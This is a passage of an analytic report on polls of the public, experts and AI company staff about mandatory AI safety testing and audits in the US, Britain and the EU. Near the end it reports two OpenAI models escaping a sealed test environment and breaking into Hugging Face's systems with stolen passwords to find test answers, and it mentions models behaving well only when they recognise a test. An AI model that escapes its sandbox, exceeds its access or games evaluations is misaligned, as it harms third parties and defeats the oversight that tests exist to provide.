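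Checks that test whether a respondent knows April is not a weekday catch bored people and crude bots, but a modern language model can pass them. The program also used a test to block bots and checked for duplicate internet addresses. Jenke and King found evidence that AI bots were unlikely to have severely contaminated their own online surveys.

Careless answers could not have produced the majority for testing. Suppose that 10% of the Maryland sample had answered carelessly but passed the checks. Support among the attentive respondents would still be 77% if all the careless ones had chosen "favour", 82% if they had split evenly, and 88% if all had chosen "oppose". Careless answers can distort small percentages much more. They could account for most of the 4% who opposed White House vetting in the Institute for Family Studies' poll.

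Taking many polls does not remove the problem if the polls draw respondents from the same source. The Maryland survey and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) both recruited respondents through the panel company Cint, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with the Annenberg surveys, which used a probability-based panel.

### Firm about checks, unsure about institutions

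Public support for having someone check powerful AI before its release looks firm. A majority supported this under every wording the AI Policy Institute tried, and the Maryland results suggest that support would survive a debate. Many supporters may never have thought about testing before a pollster raised it, but they seem to be applying a principle they already held about dangerous products.

Opinion is much less settled on which institutions should regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey of spring 2026, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. When the center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were unsure, as were 28% of heavy users. Some of that difference may come from how clearly each question offered "not sure" as an answer, but choosing between federal and state leadership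 also requires knowledge of government that many people lack.

Converse found that opinions on jobs and school desegregation were more stable than opinions on foreign aid, and that opinions on whether to leave housing and electric power to private business were the least stable. The question of whether a government office or a private auditor should test AI models is much like the one about housing and power. People could change their answers quickly once the parties took opposing sides, even if they still wanted tests.

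## Opinion in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Outside the United States, the best polling on AI safety testing comes from Britain, where about four in five adults want testing to be compulsory. There is much less evidence from the European Union and the rest of the world. Questions about a new rule also mean something different in the EU, because the law there already requires developers of the largest models to test them.

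### British polls on testing

In January 2025, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems are safe before release, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. For the poll, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online on behalf of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI.

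It is hard to tell how strict a rule these people had in mind. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes what seems to be the same 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which could require much less than proof of safety. Neither account gives the wording of the question. Sixty percent wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans, so at least 27% supported the law on safety but not that ban.

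The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design* reports that 75% of respondents believed AI chatbots must be designed to be "fully safe" before anyone can use them. Some may want that standard, which no developer could meet, but many probably meant something more modest, as with the American question on proof of safety.

ControlAI also found 82% support for mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute, a British government office that has since become the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models before release, but it cannot order a company to change a model or withhold it. Seventy-four percent supported a law making the institute a regulator, which the Labour Party had promised before it won the 2024 election.

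Two later polls found similar support for compulsory tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, polled 1,928 adults in September 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing. In March 2026, the polling company Savanta (2026) interviewed 2,204 adults online, and 78% agreed that companies should be made to test for AI-related harms before releasing products, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

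The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports images of child sexual abuse, campaigns for compulsory testing of AI models. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, it welcomes provisions in the government's Crime and Policing Bill that let approved bodies test whether models can produce such images, but points out that the provisions permit tests without requiring them. American pollsters have sometimes failed to distinguish clearly between permitting tests and requiring them.

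### Whether British support has grown

Support for compulsory tests in the three polls was 82%, 82% and 78%. The questions differed, so the small drop means little, but the figures show no growth between January 2025 and March 2026. Support for banning superintelligence also looks flat. In October 2023, 60% wanted public policy to prevent it from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), and in 2025, 60% wanted to outlaw smarter-than-human AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* nevertheless reports that worry about AI has been rising.

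*UK Compass*, a 2026 report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, argues that British support for regulation has climbed for years. It cites 62% in 2023, 72% in 2024, 89% in late 2025 and its own 85%, and says the result is not "an artefact of how you ask the question". But these figures come from three questions. The 62% and 72% are the shares who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. The 85% said Britain needs stronger laws rather than voluntary industry guidelines. Someone could want stronger laws and still say that laws would not make them more comfortable with AI.

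Only the rise from 62% to 72% comes from asking the same question in two surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes the second survey, which the institute conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They surveyed 3,513 people in October and November 2024 from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had selected at random. The ten-point rise is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. However, the first survey left out Northern Ireland, and the second deliberately included more people with low incomes or few digital skills. Weighting should correct for most of this, but the institute treats the comparison as only indicative.

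### Who should keep AI safe

The same survey is the best British evidence on institutions because it does not rely on volunteers. Eighty-eight percent of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. The institute also asked about powers to monitor risks, set safety standards and obtain safety information from developers, but not about a power to test models.

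When the institute asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it, so at least 16% chose both. Adults under 45 preferred the companies, and those over 55 preferred a regulator. Fox News found a similar age difference among American voters, with younger people more inclined to let the industry oversee itself.

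The 58% for companies is compatible with the 9% who trusted technology chief executives, because people can hold a company responsible for the safety of its products without trusting its advice on the law. Some of those outside the 9% may have been unsure rather than distrustful. In the September 2025 poll, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. A year later, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that about three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies.

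*UK Compass* tests support for government powers more strictly, because respondents had to choose between two positions. In December 2025, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, 10% preferred to trust the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily, and 11% were unsure. Forty-four percent strongly preferred the government powers.

YouGov collected the data, and the weighted sample was 2,774 adults. The report calls this an "effective" base, but its margin of error of ±2.7 points implies an effective sample of only about 1,300:

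0.25 × (1.96/0.027)² ≈ 1,317.

The survey included extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies, and weighting them down caused part of the loss of precision. The 78% estimate is still easily precise enough to establish a majority.

Eighty percent of the same respondents distrusted the government's ability to control AI. At least 58% therefore wanted the government to have these powers but doubted it could control AI. Most Americans who want their government involved in AI seem to have similar doubts about it.

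Britons view independent regulators in general more favourably than the AI Security Institute, the office that now tests AI models. Net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, was +26 for regulators and −8 for the institute, but 54% had no opinion of the institute. If the other 46% all had either a favourable or an unfavourable view, about 19% were favourable and 27% unfavourable.

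Many people must therefore support mandatory testing by an institute they have no opinion about. In January 2025, 82% of adults supported mandatory testing by the institute. If opinion of the institute was much the same then, at least 36% of adults supported this but had no opinion of the institute. They may have wanted somebody to run the tests and accepted whichever body the pollster named.

### Slower progress and foreign competition

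Britons usually put safety ahead of faster progress. In the September 2025 poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". People tend to agree with statements in agree-or-disagree questions like this one, which may have added a few points.

In the same survey, 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules. At least 27% therefore agreed with both statements, although the two are in tension. Some may have thought light rules could still require proof of safety, and others may have agreed with whatever they read.

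The British majority shrank to a narrow plurality when a pollster mentioned China. In 2024 the research company Public First asked people to choose between keeping Britain at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if other countries like China took the lead. Forty-three percent chose responsible development and 39% chose the frontier, with little difference between supporters of different parties.

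That split is much closer than the 80% to 20% that Fox News found among American voters in December 2025. The British question presented a Chinese lead as a possible result of responsible development, whereas Fox presented staying ahead of China as a reason to move fast. Britons also had no national lead over China to protect, and "responsible development" implies safety less strongly than the careful management of risks that Fox described. The result suggests that support for testing in Britain could fall sharply if voters came to believe that the country would lose its place in AI because of it.

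### Britain and the United States compared

The table pairs the questions that are most alike. All figures are percentages.

| What people judged | British poll | Britain | American poll | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | ControlAI, in TIME, January 2025 | 87 | Demand Progress, September 2025 | 76 |
| Safety first, even if AI slows down | Ada Lovelace Institute, in Parker, September 2025 | 89 | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86 |
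| Government checks, against companies managing safety themselves | *UK Compass*, December 2025 | 78 to 10 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 62 to 24 |
| Doubts about the government's ability to control or regulate AI | *UK Compass*, December 2025 | 80 | Fox News, January 2026 | 63 |

Britons appear more supportive than Americans on all three questions about safety, though by only three points on the second. The largest gap is on the choice between government and company oversight. Among people who took a side, 89% of Britons chose the government, compared with 72% of Americans.

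Wording could explain much of that gap. The British question offered a choice between halting "risky" systems and trusting the companies, while the American question included a reminder that companies understand the technology best. To establish that Britons are keener on outside checks, pollsters would need to ask the same question in both countries at about the same time.

### What EU law already requires

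The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

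These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The Act requires developers to test their models, but it does not require the models to pass or to receive official approval before release. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

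The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Makers must show that these systems meet the law's requirements before selling them, although in most cases they may do the assessment themselves. This is close to what the University of Maryland proposed to Americans in its surveys. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Parker had criticised the proposed package of amendments as a retreat from hard-won protections.

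If a country already has a law on AI, the same poll answer can mean something different there. Suppose 80% of people in both Germany and Britain want compulsory tests, but a quarter of the Germans who want them think the AI Act already requires them. If a pollster asked whether the country needed a *new* law on testing, 60% of Germans and 80% of Britons would say yes, even though support for the tests was equal. A German who said yes might also mean something stricter than the Act, such as requiring approval before a model is released.

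### The European Union and other countries

No published EU-wide poll seems to have asked whether tests for frontier models should be compulsory or who should run them. Existing surveys ask vaguer questions. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* found a strong and growing consensus in Europe and the United States that AI needs careful management. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in 2025, 84% of people in the EU said that AI in the workplace needs careful management. People who trust companies to manage AI carefully could agree with these statements and still want to leave all testing to the companies.

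Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment gives a better hint that many Germans would favour testing. Germans, like Britons and Americans, had a relatively strong preference for rules aimed at safety, though the experiment did not mention tests.

Questions about testing are also rare in the larger multi-country surveys. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published in 2025, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, but some of them may have been thinking of privacy or jobs. Comparing that figure with Britain's 82% support for mandatory testing therefore doesn't show that Britons want stricter rules than people elsewhere.

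### Why comparisons between countries go wrong

Translation can change which policy respondents think a question describes. German and Spanish each use one word for both safety and security (*Sicherheit* and *seguridad*). A German asked about a *Sicherheitstest* for AI might picture a check that hackers cannot break into the system, while a Briton asked about a safety test pictures a check that the system will not hurt anyone. Survey companies often check a translation by having a second translator put it back into English, but that would not reveal this problem, because "safety test" is a correct translation of the German word.

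Online panels cause more trouble in some countries than in others. If a share w of adults is online, national support is

S = w × (support among people online) + (1 − w) × (support among everyone else).

Online surveys reveal less about national opinion in countries where fewer adults are online. If a survey finds 85% support in a country where 95% of adults are online, national support must lie between 81% and 86%, depending on the views of those who are offline. If only 60% are online, it could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. These ranges assume that the panel represents everyone who is online. Ipsos, which runs a regular survey on AI in about 30 countries, warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

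In Britain, where nearly everyone is online, the evidence suggests that leaving out people who are offline distorts online polls only slightly. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 222 people by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk, and 65% of them had low digital skills. Among people with low digital skills, 69% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public as a whole. If an online poll missed a tenth of adults and they differed from the rest by this much, the national figure would be wrong by less than a percentage point.

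People in some countries are also more likely to agree with an interviewer than people in others. If, in each of two countries, 70% of those who answer thoughtfully support testing, but 5% of people in one and 30% in the other say yes to any question, the polls will show about 72% and 79% support.

Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. A question about tests by "the government" would therefore partly measure trust in government. Greeks might want tests as much as Indians do but support government testing less, and might prefer that the EU or a university run the tests.

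### Whether the wish for independent testers is shared

In the September 2025 British poll, 89% thought it important that AI be regulated independently, and only 1% thought it not at all important. Americans in Gallup's survey similarly preferred that independent experts, rather than developers, check AI.

British and American respondents may have different bodies in mind, however. British pollsters have usually asked about an independent regulator, a public body with legal powers and some distance from ministers, like those that oversee medicines and broadcasting. The "independent experts" in Gallup's question need not have legal powers. No British poll described here asked people to choose between a public regulator, a government institute and a private auditor, so support for AI audits by private firms is as uncertain in Britain as in the United States.

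There is too little evidence to say whether people elsewhere want independent testers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people preferred governments to technology firms in only four of the seven countries.

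## What AI experts and company staff think of testing and audits

AI specialists support safety tests and outside audits at least as strongly as the public does, but they also have doubts about the tests, and pollsters rarely ask voters about those doubts. The evidence is thinner for experts than for the public. No survey seems to have drawn a random sample of the people who build frontier models, so each result depends heavily on whom the researchers counted as an expert.

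### Who counts as an expert

In November 2022 the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and the pollster Harris surveyed American adults and, separately, 200 "tech experts". MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* describes the experts as people who worked in technology, followed technology news, attended technology conferences and belonged to professional associations in the field. They did not have to work on AI.

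Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* defines experts as people in the United States who had presented or published work at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning meeting, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. Pew emailed 7,933 people, offering most of them a $25 gift card, and 1,013 (about 13%) took part between August and October 2024. Pew could not weight the answers to match the whole profession because nobody knows its make-up. The published margin of error of ±3.1 points does not account for any difference between the people who answered and other experts.

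Only Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) have surveyed experts directly about tests and audits, and they used a much smaller and more select group. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they handpicked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Fifty-one answered (55.4%), and 25 of them worked at "AGI labs", the researchers' term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that are trying to build AI as capable as people across most mental tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI as an affiliation.

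The mix of experts in a survey affects the results. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The figure for all experts was 55%. It would have been about 44% if the sample had included three company experts for every university expert and opinions within each group had stayed the same.

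### The 2023 survey of governance specialists

Between April 26 and May 8, 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked their specialists to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table shows the statements closest to the proposals that pollsters put to the public. Some statements were optional, so fewer people rated them. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

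| What labs should do | Strongly agree (%) | Agree in total (%) | Disagree (%) | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it | 92.2 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 51 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 86.3 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 51 |
| Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 84.3 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 51 |
| Commission outside red teams before deployment | 82.4 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 51 |
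| Publish the results of outside scrutiny | 50.0 | 89.5 | 2.6 | 38 |
| Commission third-party audits of the company's governance | 45.9 | 86.5 | 2.7 | 37 |
| Treat a model's use inside the company like a release | 27.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 | 36 |
| Notify the government before deployment | 25.5 | 72.5 | 9.8 | 51 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before deployment | 17.9 | 59.0 | 15.4 | 39 |

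Of the 51 specialists who replied, 50 (98%) supported third-party audits of models. Even if all 41 who did not reply had opposed them, 54% of the 92 specialists would have been in favor.

Specialists agreed with nearly everything in the survey, though, with an average of 85.2% backing each of the 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. Strong agreement varied more between proposals. 84.3% strongly favoured auditing models, compared with 45.9% for auditing a company's governance, although the accord of September 2026 is mainly about a company's internal controls.

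The specialists were also judging what companies should do, not what the law should require. Someone could agree that labs should "commission" audits and still oppose a law requiring them. The developer would also hire the auditor in the statement, who might not be the independent examiner described in polls of the public.

Support was lower where the government had a role. Of the respondents, 72.5% supported notifying the government before deployment, and 78.4% supported registering large training runs with it. Company staff were the least keen on notification. They averaged 0.55 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.45 among academics and 1.00 among people from think tanks and nonprofits. With so few people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

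On third-party audits of models, by contrast, company staff gave nearly the same average rating as the other two groups (1.80 versus 1.82). The spread of the staff's ratings implies that the one person who disagreed was among them, so 24 of the 25 staff were in favour.

Schuett and colleagues also report that company staff were significantly more supportive of the 50 practices overall than academics or people from think tanks and nonprofits. This result is weaker than it appears because the statistical test treated the survey's 2,285 ratings as though each came from a different person, when a single supportive employee could supply 50 of them.

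### Experts and the public on regulation

In the MITRE and Harris survey, 91% of the tech experts and 82% of the public agreed that AI needs regulation to protect consumers. The gap was wider on AI assurance, which is work to establish that a system is safe and does what it should. Among the experts, 92% wanted industry to invest more in it, compared with 70% of the public.

A chart in MITRE (2023) shows that the experts were more likely than the public to agree with all four statements, whether favourable to AI or not, so part of the gap may come from members of the public who had no opinion yet. For example, 85% of experts and 71% of the public agreed that AI's main purpose is to help people, while 89% of experts and 77% of the public were concerned about deepfakes. The survey took place just before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

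Pew's 2024 surveys found experts and the public closer together. Fifty-six percent of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the public's figure had risen to 67%, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Pew does not seem to have surveyed experts again.

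Experts who want more regulation in general may not support a particular law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI that might one day have experiences, such as pain. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers averaged −0.09, close to neutral, on whether governments should pass regulation now, while the public averaged 0.81. Yet the researchers averaged 0.79 on whether developers should put safeguards in place now. Although this subject is very different from testing for cyberattacks, the results show that experts can want companies to take precautions without wanting the government to require them. Some of the 98% who backed audits in 2023 might also not want the government to require them.

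In a 2026 survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the highest level they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes one respondent who expected safety to keep coming second to rapid development. The survey measured fear of catastrophe rather than support for testing, and it closed before the summer's incidents in which companies lost control of models.

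The table sets the most similar results side by side. All figures are percentages.

| What people judged | Surveys | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks before release | Schuett and colleagues; Verasight | 98 | 89 |
| Publishing the results of tests or outside scrutiny | Schuett and colleagues; Verasight | 89 | 89 |
| Regulation of AI to protect consumers | MITRE | 91 | 82 |
| More industry spending on AI assurance | MITRE | 92 | 70 |
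| Worry that government will do too little | Pew Research Center | 56 | About 60 |
| Little or no confidence in companies | Pew Research Center | 55 | 59 |
| High concern about inaccurate information | McClain and colleagues | 70 | 66 |
| High concern about bias | McClain and colleagues | 55 | 55 |
| High concern about losing human connection | McClain and colleagues | 37 | 57 |
| High concern about job losses | McClain and colleagues | 25 | 56 |
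| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 56 | 17 |

The first two rows are less alike than the figures suggest, because Verasight asked about requirements while the specialists rated good practice. The specialists' statement on publication also made an exception for results that would unduly reveal proprietary information or themselves create a significant risk. For example, a report on how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. Verasight's question had no such exception, and respondents may not have considered one.

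Experts and the public disagree most clearly about how AI will turn out, with experts more than three times as likely to expect it to be good for the country. At least 12% of Pew's experts (56 + 56 − 100) both expected AI to do good and feared that the government would regulate it too little, so optimism about AI does not imply opposition to regulation. Their optimism does affect which harms they would look for. Experts and the public were similarly worried about false information and bias, but the public was far more worried about jobs and human contact, and no test before release could measure those effects well. Voters also want tests to cover harms ranging from national security to mental health, while company leaders propose to test for only a few catastrophic risks.

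### Company staff and open letters

Independent pollsters cannot draw a random sample of AI company staff because nobody outside the companies has a full list of employees. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI workers, has invited staff at six frontier companies to take an anonymous survey. The survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. But staff choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, so it is hard to tell whom the answers represent. The survey is about raising concerns at work, not about testing, and AIWI seems not to have published the results.

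Open letters are the main alternative to polls. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California bill on which rival polls had produced very different results. They argued that it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

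A larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask for a slowdown at that point, or for mandatory tests or audits. A few days later, the developer Simon Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324.

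A count of signatures cannot be turned into a percentage of staff who agree. If N people could have signed, a share s of them agree with the letter, and a share r of those who agree actually sign, then

signatures = N × s × r.

The 1,324 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" don't show what share of employees agreed with it. If, for example, 10,000 employees could have signed, the total could mean that 13% agreed and all of them signed, or that 90% agreed and about 15% of those signed. The letter also had no way for opponents to register disagreement, so their number is unknown.

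The pressure on employees also differed between the two letters. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so any current OpenAI staff who signed in 2024 were publicly contradicting their employer. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees with doubts may therefore have found it easy to sign in 2026, and signing may even have helped their careers. Signing against an employer's wishes is better evidence of conviction, though only for the person who signs. Giving up a job over safety is also better evidence of conviction, but people who resign are unlikely to be typical of the colleagues who stay.

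### What the companies' leaders want

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all written that outsiders should examine frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the bodies they proposed.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he had called in June for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This was a firmer version of the position in Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), which argued for outside tests of frontier systems.

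Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the government supervises. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman proposed a U.S.-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

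Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was soon reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Such a body would get its funding from the companies it examined, but Hassabis wanted most of its board members to be independent.

These are the positions of three executives, and their staff may disagree. The companies also stand to gain from the rules, because they already employ the lawyers and engineers needed for a complicated certification process that a startup would struggle with. Critics fear that the rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

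The three also do not represent the whole industry. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. They gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, but its reviewers at least judged what companies had done rather than what they said they favoured.

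### Doubts about what a test can show

Three days before their survey closed, Schuett and colleagues held a workshop with 21 of the specialists they had invited to take it. Although nearly everyone in the survey favoured audits, workshop participants said there were no adequate criteria for judging an audit's results. They also asked how anyone could test "in a falsifiable way" whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended.

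Statistics set one limit on what a test can establish. Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 failures, as many as 0.3% of attempts could still succeed. If users then made a million similar attempts, about 3,000 might work. Even this assumes that the testers were as skilled and persistent as the people who would later try to misuse the model.

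A capable model can also undermine a test by cheating. Nolan describes how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, using stolen passwords among other methods. They were looking for the answers to the test. If nobody had noticed, OpenAI might have recorded a score obtained by cheating, although the break-in itself revealed a great deal about what the models could do.

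One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a law requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. In 2023, 77.8% of the specialists who answered agreed that labs should treat internal use of a model like a release, but only 27.8% agreed strongly. The polls of the public described so far were almost entirely about models intended for release.

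### Auditors and access

No survey has measured how many people are qualified to audit a frontier model. Experts worry about a shortage, which arises partly because many of the people who know most about these models work for the companies that make them. One solution would be to borrow researchers from a rival lab, but just 59% of the specialists surveyed in 2023 supported this. Company staff were considerably more supportive than the others, though the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

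One university researcher told Pew Research Center that AI regulation was very important, but doubted that the government could bring in "enough experts to understand it enough to regulate it".

What auditors can find also depends on how much access they get. An auditor who can only send prompts to the finished product sees what its safeguards let through. The auditor needs a version without those safeguards to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. Checking whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test may require access to its internal workings and training records.

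Each of these steps exposes trade secrets and gives thieves another way to reach the model, so companies have reasons to refuse. The workshop participants asked how outsiders could examine models without revealing sensitive information. They also warned that a written record of a danger could become evidence in a lawsuit against the company.

### What "safety tested" can mean to a respondent

If a law required tests and a frontier model passed them, its developer could honestly say that testers looked for certain dangers and did not find them in the time and with the access they had, and that the model's safeguards withstood the attacks they tried. With today's methods, passing would not establish that the model is safe.

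Many people who support testing may still expect that assurance. In the polls described earlier, about three-quarters of Americans wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe, and about the same share of Britons wanted chatbots to be "fully safe" before use. A parent who hears that a chatbot has passed a government safety test may assume that testers checked its effect on children, when they spent 30 days checking whether it would help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

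The specialists surveyed in 2023 backed audits almost unanimously even though they knew about these weaknesses, presumably because an imperfect check can still catch some dangerous models. Many members of the public might reason the same way. Others might decide that a test that cannot prove safety is not worth a delay, or that companies should not release models that cannot be proven safe. Pollsters could find out by explaining what passing a test means before asking for an opinion, but the published questions include no such explanation.

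## Whether voters act on the issue

A person can want AI companies to test their models and still vote for a candidate who opposes requiring it. Intensity is how strongly a person holds a view, and salience is how much an issue weighs with that person compared with other issues, especially when voting. Support figures alone do not show how many voters would change their vote over testing, which a lawmaker needs to know when deciding whether to ignore the majority who favor it.

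Suppose 85% of voters support a policy and 10% oppose it. Let v be the share of supporters who would switch their vote to a candidate for backing the policy, and w the share of opponents who would abandon the candidate for the same reason. Backing the policy gains votes only if

0.85 × v > 0.10 × w.

Suppose 85% of voters support mandatory testing and 10% oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents vote on the issue, a candidate who backs testing gains 0.85% of the electorate and loses 1%. The candidate loses more votes than they gain whenever opponents are more than 8.5 times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue.

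### Background checks for gun buyers

Gun policy is the standard American example of broad public support not leading to a law. Federal law makes licensed dealers check a buyer's criminal record, but many private sellers do not have to. In most polls, more than 80% of Americans have supported checks on private sales too. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, 54 senators voted to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales, six short of the 60 needed. The House passed wider bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

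The 60-vote rule partly explains this, and salience probably does too. Gun safety has never been a top-five issue for most voters, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, but people who vote on that issue alone can be numerous enough to swing an election, and lawmakers have long feared the gun owners among them.

Polls may have overstated how many people would vote for background checks on gun sales. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada held referendums on requiring them for most private sales. About 48% voted yes in Maine, where the measure failed, and just over 50% in Nevada. Some voters may have liked the principle but disliked details such as the rules on lending a gun. Mandatory AI testing has never faced a referendum, so nobody knows whether the majority that supports it in polls would shrink in the same way.

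### How strongly people support testing

Between 45% and 55% of Verasight's respondents strongly supported each of its three measures on testing. Strong opposition was rare, at 3% on publishing test results and 6% on letting the federal government block a risky system. Older people felt most strongly, with 63% of those aged 65 and over strongly supporting publication, compared with 47% of those under 30.

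Strong support was even higher in Massachusetts, where it averaged 68% across nine proposed rules. Few people strongly oppose AI testing, so it does not seem to have an equivalent of the committed gun owners who vote against background checks. Companies and investors have been its most determined opponents, and they have a lot of money but few votes.

However, people who tick "strongly support" may never write to a lawmaker, give money or change their vote, and no published poll on testing seems to have asked about any of these. Gallup found similarly strong feelings about AI data centres. Seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). These answers alone would suggest that voters care about testing and data centres about equally, but only data centres became a major subject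 of campaign advertising in 2026.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Very few voters pick AI as one of the country's most important issues. Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) report which issues voters chose as the biggest and second-biggest facing the country from a list of 16. In June, 46% chose the cost of living as one of the two, 23% jobs and the economy, 13% health care and 4% AI. The share choosing AI was also 4% in May.

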